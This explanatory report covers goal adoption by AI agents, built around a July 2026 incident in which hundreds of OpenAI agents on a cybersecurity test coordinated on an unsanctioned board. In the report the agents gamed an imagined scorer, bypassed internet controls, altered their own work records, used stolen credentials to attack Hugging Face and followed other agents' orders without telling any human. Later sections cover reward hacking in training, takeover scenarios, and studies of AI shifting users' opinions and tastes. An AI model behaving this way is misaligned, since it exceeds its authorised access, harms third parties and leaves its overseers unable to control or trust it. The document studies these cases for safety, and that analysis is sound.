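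Making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program raised the team's average score by 26 points. Adding a written safety specification raised it by 32. Group chats, peer reviews and telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety didn't reliably close the gap. A goal shared by everyone was apparently easier to neglect than one assigned to a particular agent. However, the safety lead was following an order. The remedy ensures that an assigned goal reaches an agent with the authority to act on it, without requiring the other coders to care about patients.

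All nine agents in these teams worked for the same client. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that worked for different people who had to share something, such as a computing budget, a clinic's calendar or a group food order. In all four settings tested, a single agent that served everyone produced better results for the group than separate agents did. With Claude Opus 5, for example, a single agent in charge of the computing budget achieved 64% of the best possible result, while separate agents achieved 30% if they could message one another and 7% if they couldn't.

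In each of the food orders and other group bookings, one user wanted something in particular, such as only a side dish. Somebody almost always sent this request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had seen it in only 47% to 67% of cases, because it could check out before a message reached it. Agents that had seen the request honoured it 56% to 68% of the time, compared with 19% to 36% for agents that had not. Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed attempts and blocked the checkout until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, this fixed 73% of the failures, compared with 46% when they reran the attempts without the block.

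Even so, agents that had the request in view often failed to honour it. In Falcone and Castelfranchi's terms, they knew of the user's goal but hadn't adopted it. Similarly, in the clinic, when the relevant facts about an urgent patient came in over several calls and Opus 5's agents failed to book the patient in time, the agent handling the case had all of those facts more than half the time. Instructions that included a firm rule to give every urgent patient a same-day appointment raised the team's success rate from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%.

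When agents shared a computing budget, some treated one another's goals as obstacles. The GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5's agents never did. Runs with this interference usually had better overall results, so a team can do well even when its members override one another. These agents had separate users, and nobody had asked them to adopt each other's goals. Nobody had asked OpenAI's agents to do this either, before they attacked Hugging Face together in July 2026.

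## What happened when OpenAI's agents took up one another's goals in July 2026

Researchers designed the teams in those experiments, but in July 2026 about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents formed a much larger team that nobody had planned. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI published its account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), with a technical report on 26 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published theirs, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the same day, after six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which independently tests AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research.

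The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each agent received a program with a specified flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a flag, a piece of data that would prove it had broken in. Under the instructions, an agent would fail if it got the flag any other way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant them to work separately. About 95% of those involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

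Many of the tasks were impossible because the specified flaw gave no way to reach the flag. OpenAI states in its technical report that 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Being stuck may not be the only reason the agents went looking for help. OpenAI also found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to end up on the board, and an agent that can't solve its task has longer to look around.

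The board began on the evening of 8 July. An agent that had decided its task was impossible found that it could leave notes in a software store shared by all the agents, and it asked for ideas. Within hours, more than 50 agents were posting. By the end of 13 July, agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, bypassed the controls that kept them off the internet, and sometimes altered parts of the records of their own work.

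### From solving a task to helping the group

A few hours after the board began, agents had found a way to work out the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. OpenAI's grader checked only the flag, so they could have submitted it and received full marks. But some of them had read the published paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would also read their work to check that they had used the specified flaw. There was no such scorer, but they spent the next few days trying to fool it.

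By then their goal had changed. Their instructions were to break into a program through a particular flaw, and fooling a scorer didn't help them do that. An agent that wanted to follow the instructions but found it couldn't might have reported that the task was impossible. These agents behaved as if they wanted to pass, much as the later versions of o3 sided more with the grader. A student who cheats in an exam may have changed her goal in the same way, or may never have had the goal her teacher intended.

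Agents became interested in Hugging Face because they hoped it held records of other agents' attempts at the test, which might show how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined the attack on 11 July, in the hour when the most agents joined. They had an AI model sort the reasons these agents gave in their written reasoning, and an agent could give more than one.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
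|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to its task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Access or credentials that agents could share | 66 |
| Seeing what it might find | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

The model classified understanding the scorer as the main reason for about 60% of the agents, and finding solutions or records as the main reason for about 30%. So for most of them the attack was still a means of passing their own test, though often a vague one. The agent that first ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers and later helped to lead the attack was hoping to find old records of its task. It added that it had plenty of budget left and could "help broader ecosystem".

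OpenAI reports that some agents went further and stopped reasoning about what would help with their own tasks. They began to collect information and access that might be useful to the group instead. One wrote that its task had originally been an exploit challenge but "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". OpenAI does not say how many agents did this. Only 21 of the 100 agents in the table mentioned helping others when they joined, although more may have come to care about it later.

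We can mostly explain the attack agent by agent, since nearly all the agents wanted to know about the scorer and each could see that others were looking for the same thing. One might also say, following List, that the group itself had the goal of attacking Hugging Face, but the group was not especially coherent. OpenAI quotes an agent complaining that another's programs were blocking its work and that the other agents had ignored its requests to pause.

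### How one agent's assignments spread

About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes and handed over its projects. This resembled Bostrom's expectation that software would let a copy carry on the original's work.

The newcomer decided to delegate and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that took them on often passed parts of the work to others. Wijk and colleagues traced 30 randomly chosen agents and found that 9 had received an assignment that originated with the newcomer. Because the sample was small, the true share of agents could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

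OpenAI had given the coordinator no authority over the other agents, but they followed it anyway. They also followed rules that agents had made up on the board, such as a "hold" to make everyone wait and a "veto" to stop a plan. Sometimes they did little more than take orders. One agent wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused because it reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to a real company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent welcomed this as an "authorization" and went ahead.

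In other cases, an agent seems to have adopted the intended outcome of an order as a goal, as well as following the order. One team had prepared a file that its members hoped would make an impossible task possible, and only one of them was supposed to write to the shared copy. The file disappeared and its owner didn't answer. A teammate looked up what the team had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, and uploaded its own copy when nobody objected. A habit of following instructions would not explain why it found another way to restore the file when the first one failed. But it may also have wanted the file for its own task.

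If agents had adopted their leaders' goals in Falcone and Castelfranchi's sense, they should have dropped those goals when the leaders did. The incident came close to testing this. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, probably because something outside the test shut them down. All eleven agents that the investigators had identified as the most important leaders of the attack were gone by early that morning, and work on Hugging Face fell sharply. But most of the other attackers had gone too, and the attack had revealed nothing useful about the scorer, so the remaining agents had other reasons to lose interest.

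### Agents that gave up their own runs

Some of the group's experiments could help only other agents. An agent stopped running once it submitted its answer, so it couldn't watch the scorer at work. It could arrange for information to reach the board afterwards, but this might spoil its own submission. Other experiments could crash the agent that tried them. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and sometimes pressured them. One agent promised to take part and then tried to delay for two hours. When another urged it to honour its commitment because the results would save hundreds, it reasoned that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget but that fairness required it to go ahead. Wijk and colleagues saw several volunteers crash or end their own runs in such experiments.

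These sacrifices are often smaller than they appear. Many volunteers had already seen the correct flag and believed the scorer would fail them for it. Suppose an experiment would let three more agents pass but ruin the volunteer's own chance, and the volunteer values another agent's success at a fraction w of its own. The volunteer should take part if 3w is greater than its own chance of passing. If that chance is 1%, w only has to exceed 1/300, but if it is 50%, w has to exceed 1/6. A volunteer that expects to fail anyway therefore shows that it gives other agents' success some weight, but perhaps very little.

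One agent with a very large budget left asked whether it would be forfeiting its chance. It agreed after others pressed it, reasoning that its own run was worth "maybe already near zero" because it too believed it had disqualified itself. The agent that had first proposed sending back information about the scorer, however, removed its own version of the experiment minutes before submitting its answer, because the risk of failing its task seemed too high for what the others would learn.

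Smaller favours are better evidence that agents valued other agents' success. Agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some wrote that this was altruistic. Wijk and colleagues found only a few explicit trades, and they didn't notice agents trying to benefit from the board while leaving the work to others. An agent might still have expected a busy board to help it eventually, or it might have had only a habit of sharing. Experimenters could test for a habit by telling an agent that nobody was reading the board any more and seeing whether it kept posting.

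### Agents that refused

Agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some asked themselves whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it". Of 533 agents already on the board when the attack took off, more than 90% joined in. Some of the rest may have run out of budget or been busy with other projects, rather than refusing.

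A few agents clearly refused. Wijk and colleagues describe one that decided the attack was malicious and that it should stay away. OpenAI quotes others, including one that saw agents gaining control of Hugging Face's machines and wrote "clearly unethical. We won't." According to OpenAI, some agents took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data.

Others objected to particular acts but continued the attack. One avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but went on using credentials it had no right to. Another asked on the board whether to email the owner of a private dataset to request access. A second agent vetoed the email because it would be manipulating a real person, and the agent that had asked obeyed. Judging by its name on the board, the agent that vetoed the email was the one that had found the credentials for Hugging Face and posted them for everyone.

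None of the agents told a human what was going on. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model search all the records for agents that had considered telling someone, and it found between three and six. One of these agents decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task.

### What training had rewarded

OpenAI named four patterns that contributed to the incident: cheating for reward, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and "agents adopting goals from one another". It found that agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed to them.

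OpenAI looked for the origins of this behaviour in the research model's training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward. Another agent had to make a post on a practice social media site show a particular update time, though the site gave it no way to set one. It took control of the machine, changed the time and was rewarded too. OpenAI also used an AI model to search the reasoning from one training run that contributed to the research model, and found that agents probed their surroundings in this way more often as the run went on.

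The communication may have started with OpenAI training its agents to divide up tasks and exchange information when it gives them a tool for this. In May, some agents without that tool began leaving notes for one another during training. In the first note, an agent asked whether anybody had a missing file. In the run that OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication hardly changed, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, became much more common. OpenAI believes that the agents extended what they had learned from working together with permission.

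If so, developers gave the agents the goal of helping colleagues on a shared task, and the agents applied it to strangers with different tasks. Helping strangers would be a new goal relative to training, much as running to the right was for the CoinRun agent. This would also help explain why agents accepted work from a coordinator they knew nothing about.

The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive, because OpenAI has not reported training the same model without the rewarded cheating or without the collaboration tool to see whether the behaviour disappears. Whatever training contributed, the behaviour also depended heavily on the test conditions. When OpenAI later tested how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks, using ChatGPT's software and standing instructions could cut the rate by a factor of more than 100.

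### Obedience, or actions that nobody directed

An essay in Social Europe, an online political magazine, argues that the incident proves the agents had no agency. Its author defines agency as the capacity to originate one's own goals, and suggests testing for it by checking whether a system can refuse a task because of its own values or interests. Fernandez Macias (2026), in a working paper for the European Commission, similarly argues that a system with genuine agency could refuse and resist as human workers can.

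According to the Social Europe essay, the agents stayed wholly focused on goals that people had set them, even though many were absurd. The author argues that real agents would have questioned their tasks, or broken out to be free. The author acknowledges that people also carry out absurd orders, but replies that they could refuse. A person who obeys a bad order has to overcome her own judgement or discomfort, while these systems "have nothing to overcome".

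It is hard to say whom the agents were obeying. OpenAI had told them to use one flaw in one program, and those that attacked Hugging Face ignored this. If those agents were obeying anyone, it was an imaginary scorer or another agent. Refusing to join the group often meant doing what OpenAI had asked, so a refusal shows little about whether an agent could originate a goal.

The author dismisses the refusals as statistical variation because the same models refused in some runs and joined in others. But the agents were in different situations, since each had its own task and its own experience of the board, and even people with firm principles sometimes give in. Experimenters could learn more by repeating the moment of decision, which nobody can do with a person. They could put an agent in front of the board 100 times when the target belonged to a real company and 100 times when it was a copy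 that OpenAI had built for the test. If the agent refused twice in each condition, the refusals might well be noise. If it refused 30 times when the target was real and twice when it was a copy, it would be responding to the harm.

Even then, the refusal test would not show where the agent's values came from. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so a model could pass the test by applying values it had been taught. The test detects whether a system has a reason to resist an instruction. Some of these agents evidently had one, since one limited its attack and another gave up the idea of an email. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that they had nothing to overcome.

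The agents that set aside their own tasks present a different problem for the essay. The essay explains the sacrifices by noting that AI systems routinely start and stop copies of themselves, that developers had trained these models to help each other, and that "sacrifice" is only a word they have learned to use. This may well explain the agents' behavior, but behavior that training causes is not necessarily behavior that people assigned. OpenAI trained agents to work together through a particular tool, and nobody there asked them to ruin their own test results to help strangers. If every effect of training counts as an assigned goal, the claim that machines pursue only assigned goals becomes true by definition, which was also the problem with Samuel's claim.

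The essay's claim is easier to defend if it means that the agents had no new final goal. For most of them the attack was a means to something else, and the wish to help others may have been too. Helping is the strongest candidate for a final goal, because some agents did it without expecting anything back, but nobody knows whether they would have continued outside the test.

OpenAI describes the incident as evidence that agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed". No human ordered the attack, but that leaves open where the agents' goals came from. OpenAI chose the tasks, trained the research model to be persistent and collaborative, and ran the test without many of its usual safeguards. Its account of the training makes the actions look less spontaneous than the phrase might suggest. No human directed the refusals either, so they are consistent with OpenAI's description. OpenAI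 takes them as a sign that some ethical limits remained active in individual agents while the group went further beyond its tasks. The Social Europe author argues that responsibility stays with the people who set the goals and conditions. California has since brought the question of responsibility to court by suing OpenAI.

Cotra, giving her own view and not METR's, said she had expected to find the agents stealing answers and was surprised that they were so interested in the scorer and so willing to help one another. She thinks the incident was more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to an AI takeover, which she imagines starting inside an AI company. She thinks agents could probably set up their own hidden operation within another six months. The agents made little effort to hide from people this time, but she thinks they easily could have if they had wanted to fool people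 instead of an automated scorer.

The agents that gave up their own runs support part of Cotra's argument, because a project that no longer depends on any one agent is harder to stop. The founder's work continued under its successor, and other agents kept using the board after the founder's first messages had served their purpose. The refusals offer little reassurance, since they were few and none led to a report. But her estimate also depends on future agents having a goal worth hiding for a long time. The agents in July wanted to pass a test or help others pass it, which would give them little reason to run a company once the test was over. Her "halfway" is a judgement about how serious the behaviour was, which nobody has a way to measure.

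### How far the evidence can be trusted

Most of what outsiders know about the agents' motives comes from Wijk and colleagues, who agreed with OpenAI to limit their work to seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public, and it let them publish only thirty pieces of the agents' reasoning word for word. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They acknowledge they were aware that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, but they stand by their conclusions.

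The investigators had records of about 1,300 agents, many of the records millions of tokens long, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Once it described an agent's deceptive message to Hugging Face without making clear that the message was deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that it was lying to them, but they doubted that they would have noticed. The figures for motives are especially uncertain, because the investigators had no time to check them carefully. The figures for how many agents used the board are more reliable. In a test on 100 random messages, the analysis identified the likely author of all but one.

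Wijk and colleagues chose records mainly by searching for agents that had come across the board. These were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched, and agents with impossible tasks and large budgets were much more likely to be among them. So although over 90% of the agents on the board joined the attack, the same share of all OpenAI's agents would not necessarily have done so.

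An agent's written reasoning also may not reveal why it acts. Experiments could help. For example, researchers could tell some agents that the scorer checked only the flag and see whether they still tried to attack Hugging Face. But Wijk and colleagues could not run the research model, so they could study only what the agents had already done and written. OpenAI has since locked the model away from its own researchers too.

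### Counting incidents

The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain, collects reports of AI systems ignoring instructions, getting round safeguards, making up a user's consent or acting against a user's intentions. It had recorded more than 1,600 reported incidents in 2026 when Mint, an Indian newspaper, ran a column about them. According to the column, incidents have become more serious.

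A count like this can show that such behaviour happens outside laboratories and in many forms, and it can help researchers find cases to investigate. It can't show how likely the behaviour is without a figure for how often people use AI systems. If people used twice as many agents and each was as reliable as before, the number of incidents would double. The count would also rise if journalists and users became more interested in reporting incidents. Incidents are also hard to count, since the attack on Hugging Face could be one incident or 700.

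The number is even weaker evidence about goals. An agent that ignores an instruction may have misunderstood it, lost track of it during a long task, or wanted something else. The same total could include both Bird's cancelled Pilates booking, where an agent may have misread a question, and the attack on Hugging Face. Hundreds of agents spent days discussing what they were doing in that attack, and investigators who read the discussions still disagree about what the agents wanted.

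## Studies of how machines change what people and organisations want

The agents that attacked Hugging Face adopted goals from other machines, and people can adopt goals from machines too. But a machine can also change a person's opinions or choices without changing her goals. Suppose Maya buys a step counter. If she reads in its app that walking protects the heart and believes it, her opinion has changed. If the step counter buzzes and she gets off the bus a stop early, her choice has changed, although she may still want only to be healthy. Her goal has changed if she now wants to raise the count for its own sake, and walks round the kitchen late at night because rain kept her indoors. Most studies measure opinions, which takes only a minute with a questionnaire. Some measure choices, and very few test whether goals have changed.

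### When a score replaces an aim

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls one such change value capture (*Value Capture*, 2024). A person or group starts with values that are rich, subtle or still developing. Their surroundings offer a simplified version of those values, usually a number, and they adopt it unaltered and let it dominate their decisions. Nguyen describes a couple on holiday in Europe with a relative of his who refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and who cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily step target. Nguyen guesses that the couple never decided steps were more important than art or friendship.

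Someone can aim at a score without being captured by it. Maya might want to feel less stiff after days at a desk, and use 10,000 steps as a convenient target. The steps are still a means if she checks after three months whether she feels better, and takes up swimming if she doesn't. She is captured if she judges how well she is doing by the count alone. She may still sincerely say that she cares about her health, so asking her what she values might not reveal the change.

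The test experimenters use on rats would work better. Suppose a doctor tells Maya that walking is damaging her knees. She will stop if her goal is health, but she will probably carry on if her goal is the count on her watch. A flat battery would help show whether she loves walking or the number, because she would wait for the watch to charge only if she wanted the number.

The step counter doesn't need a goal of its own to change what Maya wants. On Falcone and Castelfranchi's account, she can adopt a goal only from someone who already has it. The manufacturer may have wanted her to keep wearing the watch, but perhaps nobody wanted a high count for its own sake until she did.

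Nguyen's main evidence comes from a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before a magazine began to rank the schools, students often chose by visiting them and thinking about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. Afterwards, most students in the online discussions that Espeland and Sauder read seemed to assume that they should aim for the highest-ranked school. Many schools also gave up distinctive missions, such as serving poor communities nearby. But a school that fell in the rankings lost donations and applicants, so its administrators had reason to chase a higher place even if their own values hadn't changed. Nguyen therefore counts the students as captured but says that the schools may only have responded to incentives. Some students also responded to incentives, since employers look at rankings too.

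The United Nations' Human Development Index is a clearer example of a change in what organisations want. Its creators warned at length that it oversimplified the quality of life, yet governments became intent on raising their rank, even though no concrete reward depended on it. They may have wanted the prestige. By contrast, Merton's officials, who came to value their rules for their own sake, had careers that depended on following them.

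Nguyen objects to ready-made values because people can't fit them to their own lives. He has no objection to getting values from outside, which everyone does. He was miserable when he tried to move up rock climbing's standard difficulty scale, and much happier once he began looking for elegant climbs. Still, many people buy a step counter because they hope its count will become their goal, and Nguyen accepts that the benefit sometimes outweighs the harm.

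### Writing with an assistant that takes sides

Experiments on AI writing assistants provide much better evidence of cause and effect, but they measure changes in opinions rather than wants. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant built on GPT-3 that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made it argue for social media in one group and against it in the other.

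Each assistant made people about twice as likely to argue its side in their posts. In a survey afterwards, 45% of people whose assistant favoured social media said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The assistants shifted the posts by about 0.5 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary) and the survey answers by about 0.2.

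Some people accepted suggestions to save time, and the posts of those who finished quickest shifted most. But people wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text, and even the posts of those who spent four to six minutes on the task shifted noticeably. When the assistant contradicted a person's own view, only 30% noticed that its suggestions were one-sided. People took the survey straight after writing, so it can't show whether their new opinions lasted. Jakesch and colleagues had also chosen a subject on which they expected few people to have fixed views.

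Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues tested more contentious subjects in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. In two experiments with 2,582 people, opinions again moved towards the assistant's position. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* lists the death penalty and voting rights for felons among the subjects, and reports a shift of about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. Williams-Ceci says in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* that she was surprised that neither warning people about the bias beforehand nor explaining it afterwards reduced the shift.

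According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, the suggestions also changed people's views more than ready-written arguments did. The researchers attribute this to people's tendency to adopt views they write down. This can't be the full explanation, because Particle.news reports that people's views shifted even when they didn't accept the suggested text. Perhaps considering a suggestion while forming one's own argument is enough to change one's view.

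The experimenters told their assistants to favour one side, which companies presumably don't do, but ordinary models are biased too. *IssueBench* (2025) combined 212 political issues, each framed in three ways, with 3,916 kinds of writing request, and found that the models it tested had strikingly similar biases on most issues. These biases may well be weaker than those in the experiments, but if they are similar across models, a user can't avoid them by switching to another assistant.

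Machines can also change people's choices immediately. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of twelve faces looked more happy or more sad, saw an AI's answer, and could then change their own. They changed it in about 33% of cases when the AI disagreed with them and in 0.3% when it agreed. Those who switched may have thought the AI was right, or may only have deferred to it.

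An opinion about the death penalty could lead someone to campaign against it, but none of these experiments tested for that. Researchers could have done so by offering participants the chance, some weeks later, to volunteer an hour for a campaign. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) deals more directly with goals, arguing that AI systems can make social arrangements look inevitable, which discourages people from imagining that they could change them. People can't pursue an outcome that never occurs to them, so a machine might remove a goal without arguing against it. The argument is conceptual, and nobody has measured how often AI systems have this effect.

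### Rearranging people's feeds

Social media companies use algorithms to decide which posts each user sees first, and researchers have recently found ways to change that order without the companies' help. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, wrote a browser extension that moved posts up or down on X if they expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic practices. The 1,256 participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 (warm). After a week, those who saw fewer such posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer than a comparison group, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues say that each difference is as large as the change in American society over about three years.

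A longer experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), had similar results. It tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X, with 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 presidential election. Some rankings promoted posts likely to appeal to both parties, and another added reliable news. On average, the rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings for their own party and for the other by about 1.5 degrees. They had no detectable effect on empathy for the other side or on support for political violence. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also found little change after brief exposure to one-sided recommendations on YouTube.

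In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied the feed X used in 2023, rather than one designed by researchers. They randomly assigned 4,965 paid participants to use either that feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed made opinions on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching the algorithm off for people who already used it had no such effect.

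The explanation seems to be that people keep following the accounts they chose while the algorithm was on, so they continue to see those posts after turning it off. Those who switched to the algorithm were more likely to follow conservative accounts (11.7% did, against 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed). Researchers who only test turning an algorithm off could therefore wrongly conclude that it never had any influence.

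Gauthier and colleagues came closest to measuring goals when they asked people to rank policy areas by importance. People who switched to the algorithm gave more priority to issues such as immigration and crime. But people, like Zhou and Ackerman's models, may not work harder for what they rank higher. The algorithm had no effect on which party people identified with. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that deeper political identities may take much longer than a few weeks to change.

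### A recommender that gains by changing tastes

None of these experiments shows a machine changing what people want because it gains from doing so. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) explains how this could happen.

Suppose Leo watches five minutes of gardening videos a day. If he came to prefer videos of people quarrelling, he would watch eight minutes a day, because there are more of them. Changing his taste would take ten days of showing him quarrels, and he would watch only two minutes a day during that time. Over ten days, a recommender gets 50 minutes by serving Leo's taste and 20 by changing it. Over thirty days, it gets 150 minutes by serving his taste and 10 × 2 + 20 × 8 = 180 by changing it. The totals are equal after 20 days, so a recommender rewarded in training for total viewing over a month will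 tend to show him quarrels.

In Carroll and colleagues' model, a list of numbers u describes a user's tastes at a given moment, another list x describes the item he picks, and his engagement is u·x, which is high when the two match. The recommender's reward is the sum of u·x over all the steps, regardless of whether the user already had those tastes or the recommender produced them. To measure the difference, Carroll and colleagues ran three recommenders with simulated users and scored the users' choices again using the tastes each user had at the start.

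| Recommender | Engagement by users' tastes at the time | Engagement by their original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Considers only the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Plans ahead, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The recommender that planned ahead scored best of the three on the usual measure, but its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by the users' original tastes. Nobody had told it to change those tastes, so if it had a goal at all, changing them was what this report calls an unassigned instrumental goal.

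The results show that such an incentive can exist, but not how common it is, because Carroll and colleagues deliberately made some of their users' tastes more profitable than others. Real platforms may differ. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, the alternative rankings slightly reduced use of Facebook and Reddit but increased use of X by about 0.3 minutes a day. A person's original tastes are also an imperfect standard for judging harm, since a friend who taught Leo to love jazz would count as having harmed him. Carroll and colleagues therefore included a second standard in the penalty, the tastes users would have developed if they had seen random recommendations.

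### Asking a machine what is right

People also ask machines directly what they should value. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such requests in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. One model filtered out conversations where they hardly came up, such as those about code, and another, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest. The figures in the table come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

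| Level | What the user does | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Occasionally asks for the AI's opinion on values but keeps the final say | 1 in 70 |
| Moderate | Regularly relies on it to judge right and wrong, for example by asking whether he is a good person | 1 in 210 |
| Severe | Systematically hands moral judgement over to it | 1 in 2,100 |

Together these make up about 2% of conversations. Users nearly always asked for the verdicts, often about a partner or relative, and rarely argued with the answers. For instance, Claude would call the other person toxic or manipulative without asking what the user wanted from the relationship.

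The ratings measure only what Sharma and colleagues call potential. They consider a person's value judgement distorted if it isn't true to her own values, and a transcript seldom shows what those are. A woman who asks whether she was wrong to leave her husband may be about to adopt Claude's answer, or she may have made up her mind and want support. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual distortion, such as expressions of regret. They found none for value judgements in the main sample, but they found them for actions in about 1 conversation in 5,600, where users had sent messages that Claude wrote and then said things like "it wasn't me". Someone whose values had changed would probably feel no regret, so this method is least likely to detect the most complete distortions.

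The ratings are somewhat rough. Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of a human rater's more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale it could still confuse moderate cases with severe ones. To find out whether anyone's goals had changed, researchers would need to interview people before they began using an assistant and again months later, and compare them with people who hadn't used one.

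Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than to others. Training a model on those ratings could therefore make it more likely to give verdicts, much as OpenAI's use of ratings probably made GPT-4o more likely to flatter people. Such conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 among users who gave feedback. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether this happened because the model changed, because users changed, or only because different users chose to give feedback.

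### Publishers and parties on Facebook

Organisations adjust to algorithms too. In 2018 Facebook changed its News Feed to give more weight to posts that drew comments and reshares, saying it wanted to encourage meaningful interactions between people. In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on internal documents about the results. Posts that made people angry did well under the new ranking. The head of the publisher BuzzFeed complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to make bad content or lose their audience. One Polish political party told Facebook's researchers that the change had led it to go from half negative posts to 80% negative.

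That figure is the party's own estimate, and a party has reason to blame Facebook for its own negativity. Even if the figure is accurate, it shows a change in what the party chose to do, not necessarily in what it wanted. Some of the parties that had become more negative told the researchers they were worried about the long-term effects on democracy, which suggests they still had their old aims and disliked what they were doing to achieve them. They were in the same position as the law schools. If Facebook had reversed the change, a party that only wanted votes would have had less reason to be so negative, but one that had come to value attention for its own sake would have looked for another way to get it.

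Experiments on individual users can't detect how a platform's ranking influences what publishers write. A browser extension changes what one person sees, but publishers go on writing for everyone else's feed. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* makes this point about an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect on polarisation. Stray and colleagues expect that their rankings would have a larger effect if a platform adopted them, partly because people would then have a reason to post different things.

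### Institutions that need people less

An institution's aims might also change without any change in what people want. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could eventually happen to economies, states and cultures. People keep these systems roughly in line with human interests partly by voting, striking and boycotting companies. The systems also stay in line because they need people. Companies make what households will buy, and households can buy it mainly because companies pay them to work. A government that relies on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy and educated.

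If AI systems did most of the work, the second kind of influence would disappear and the first would weaken. A strike achieves little if the employer doesn't need the strikers. This could happen without any AI system seeking power, because a company that insisted on human oversight would lose business to one that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues expect problems in one area to spread to others, as companies that profit from replacing people use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion. They think people could lose control permanently, even if each AI system did what its designers intended. Sharma and colleagues add that something similar could begin earlier, if people working with AI outcompete those working alone but produce work that reflects their own values less well.

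One reply is that the process might not get that far. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, among others, for assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. But the loss of power could itself interrupt that progress. If wages fell sharply, companies would lose customers, and millions of angry people would still be able to vote. Much would then depend on whether people lost their jobs before they lost their political influence. A slow decline that left most people comfortable would be harder to resist, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that economic growth could hide it.

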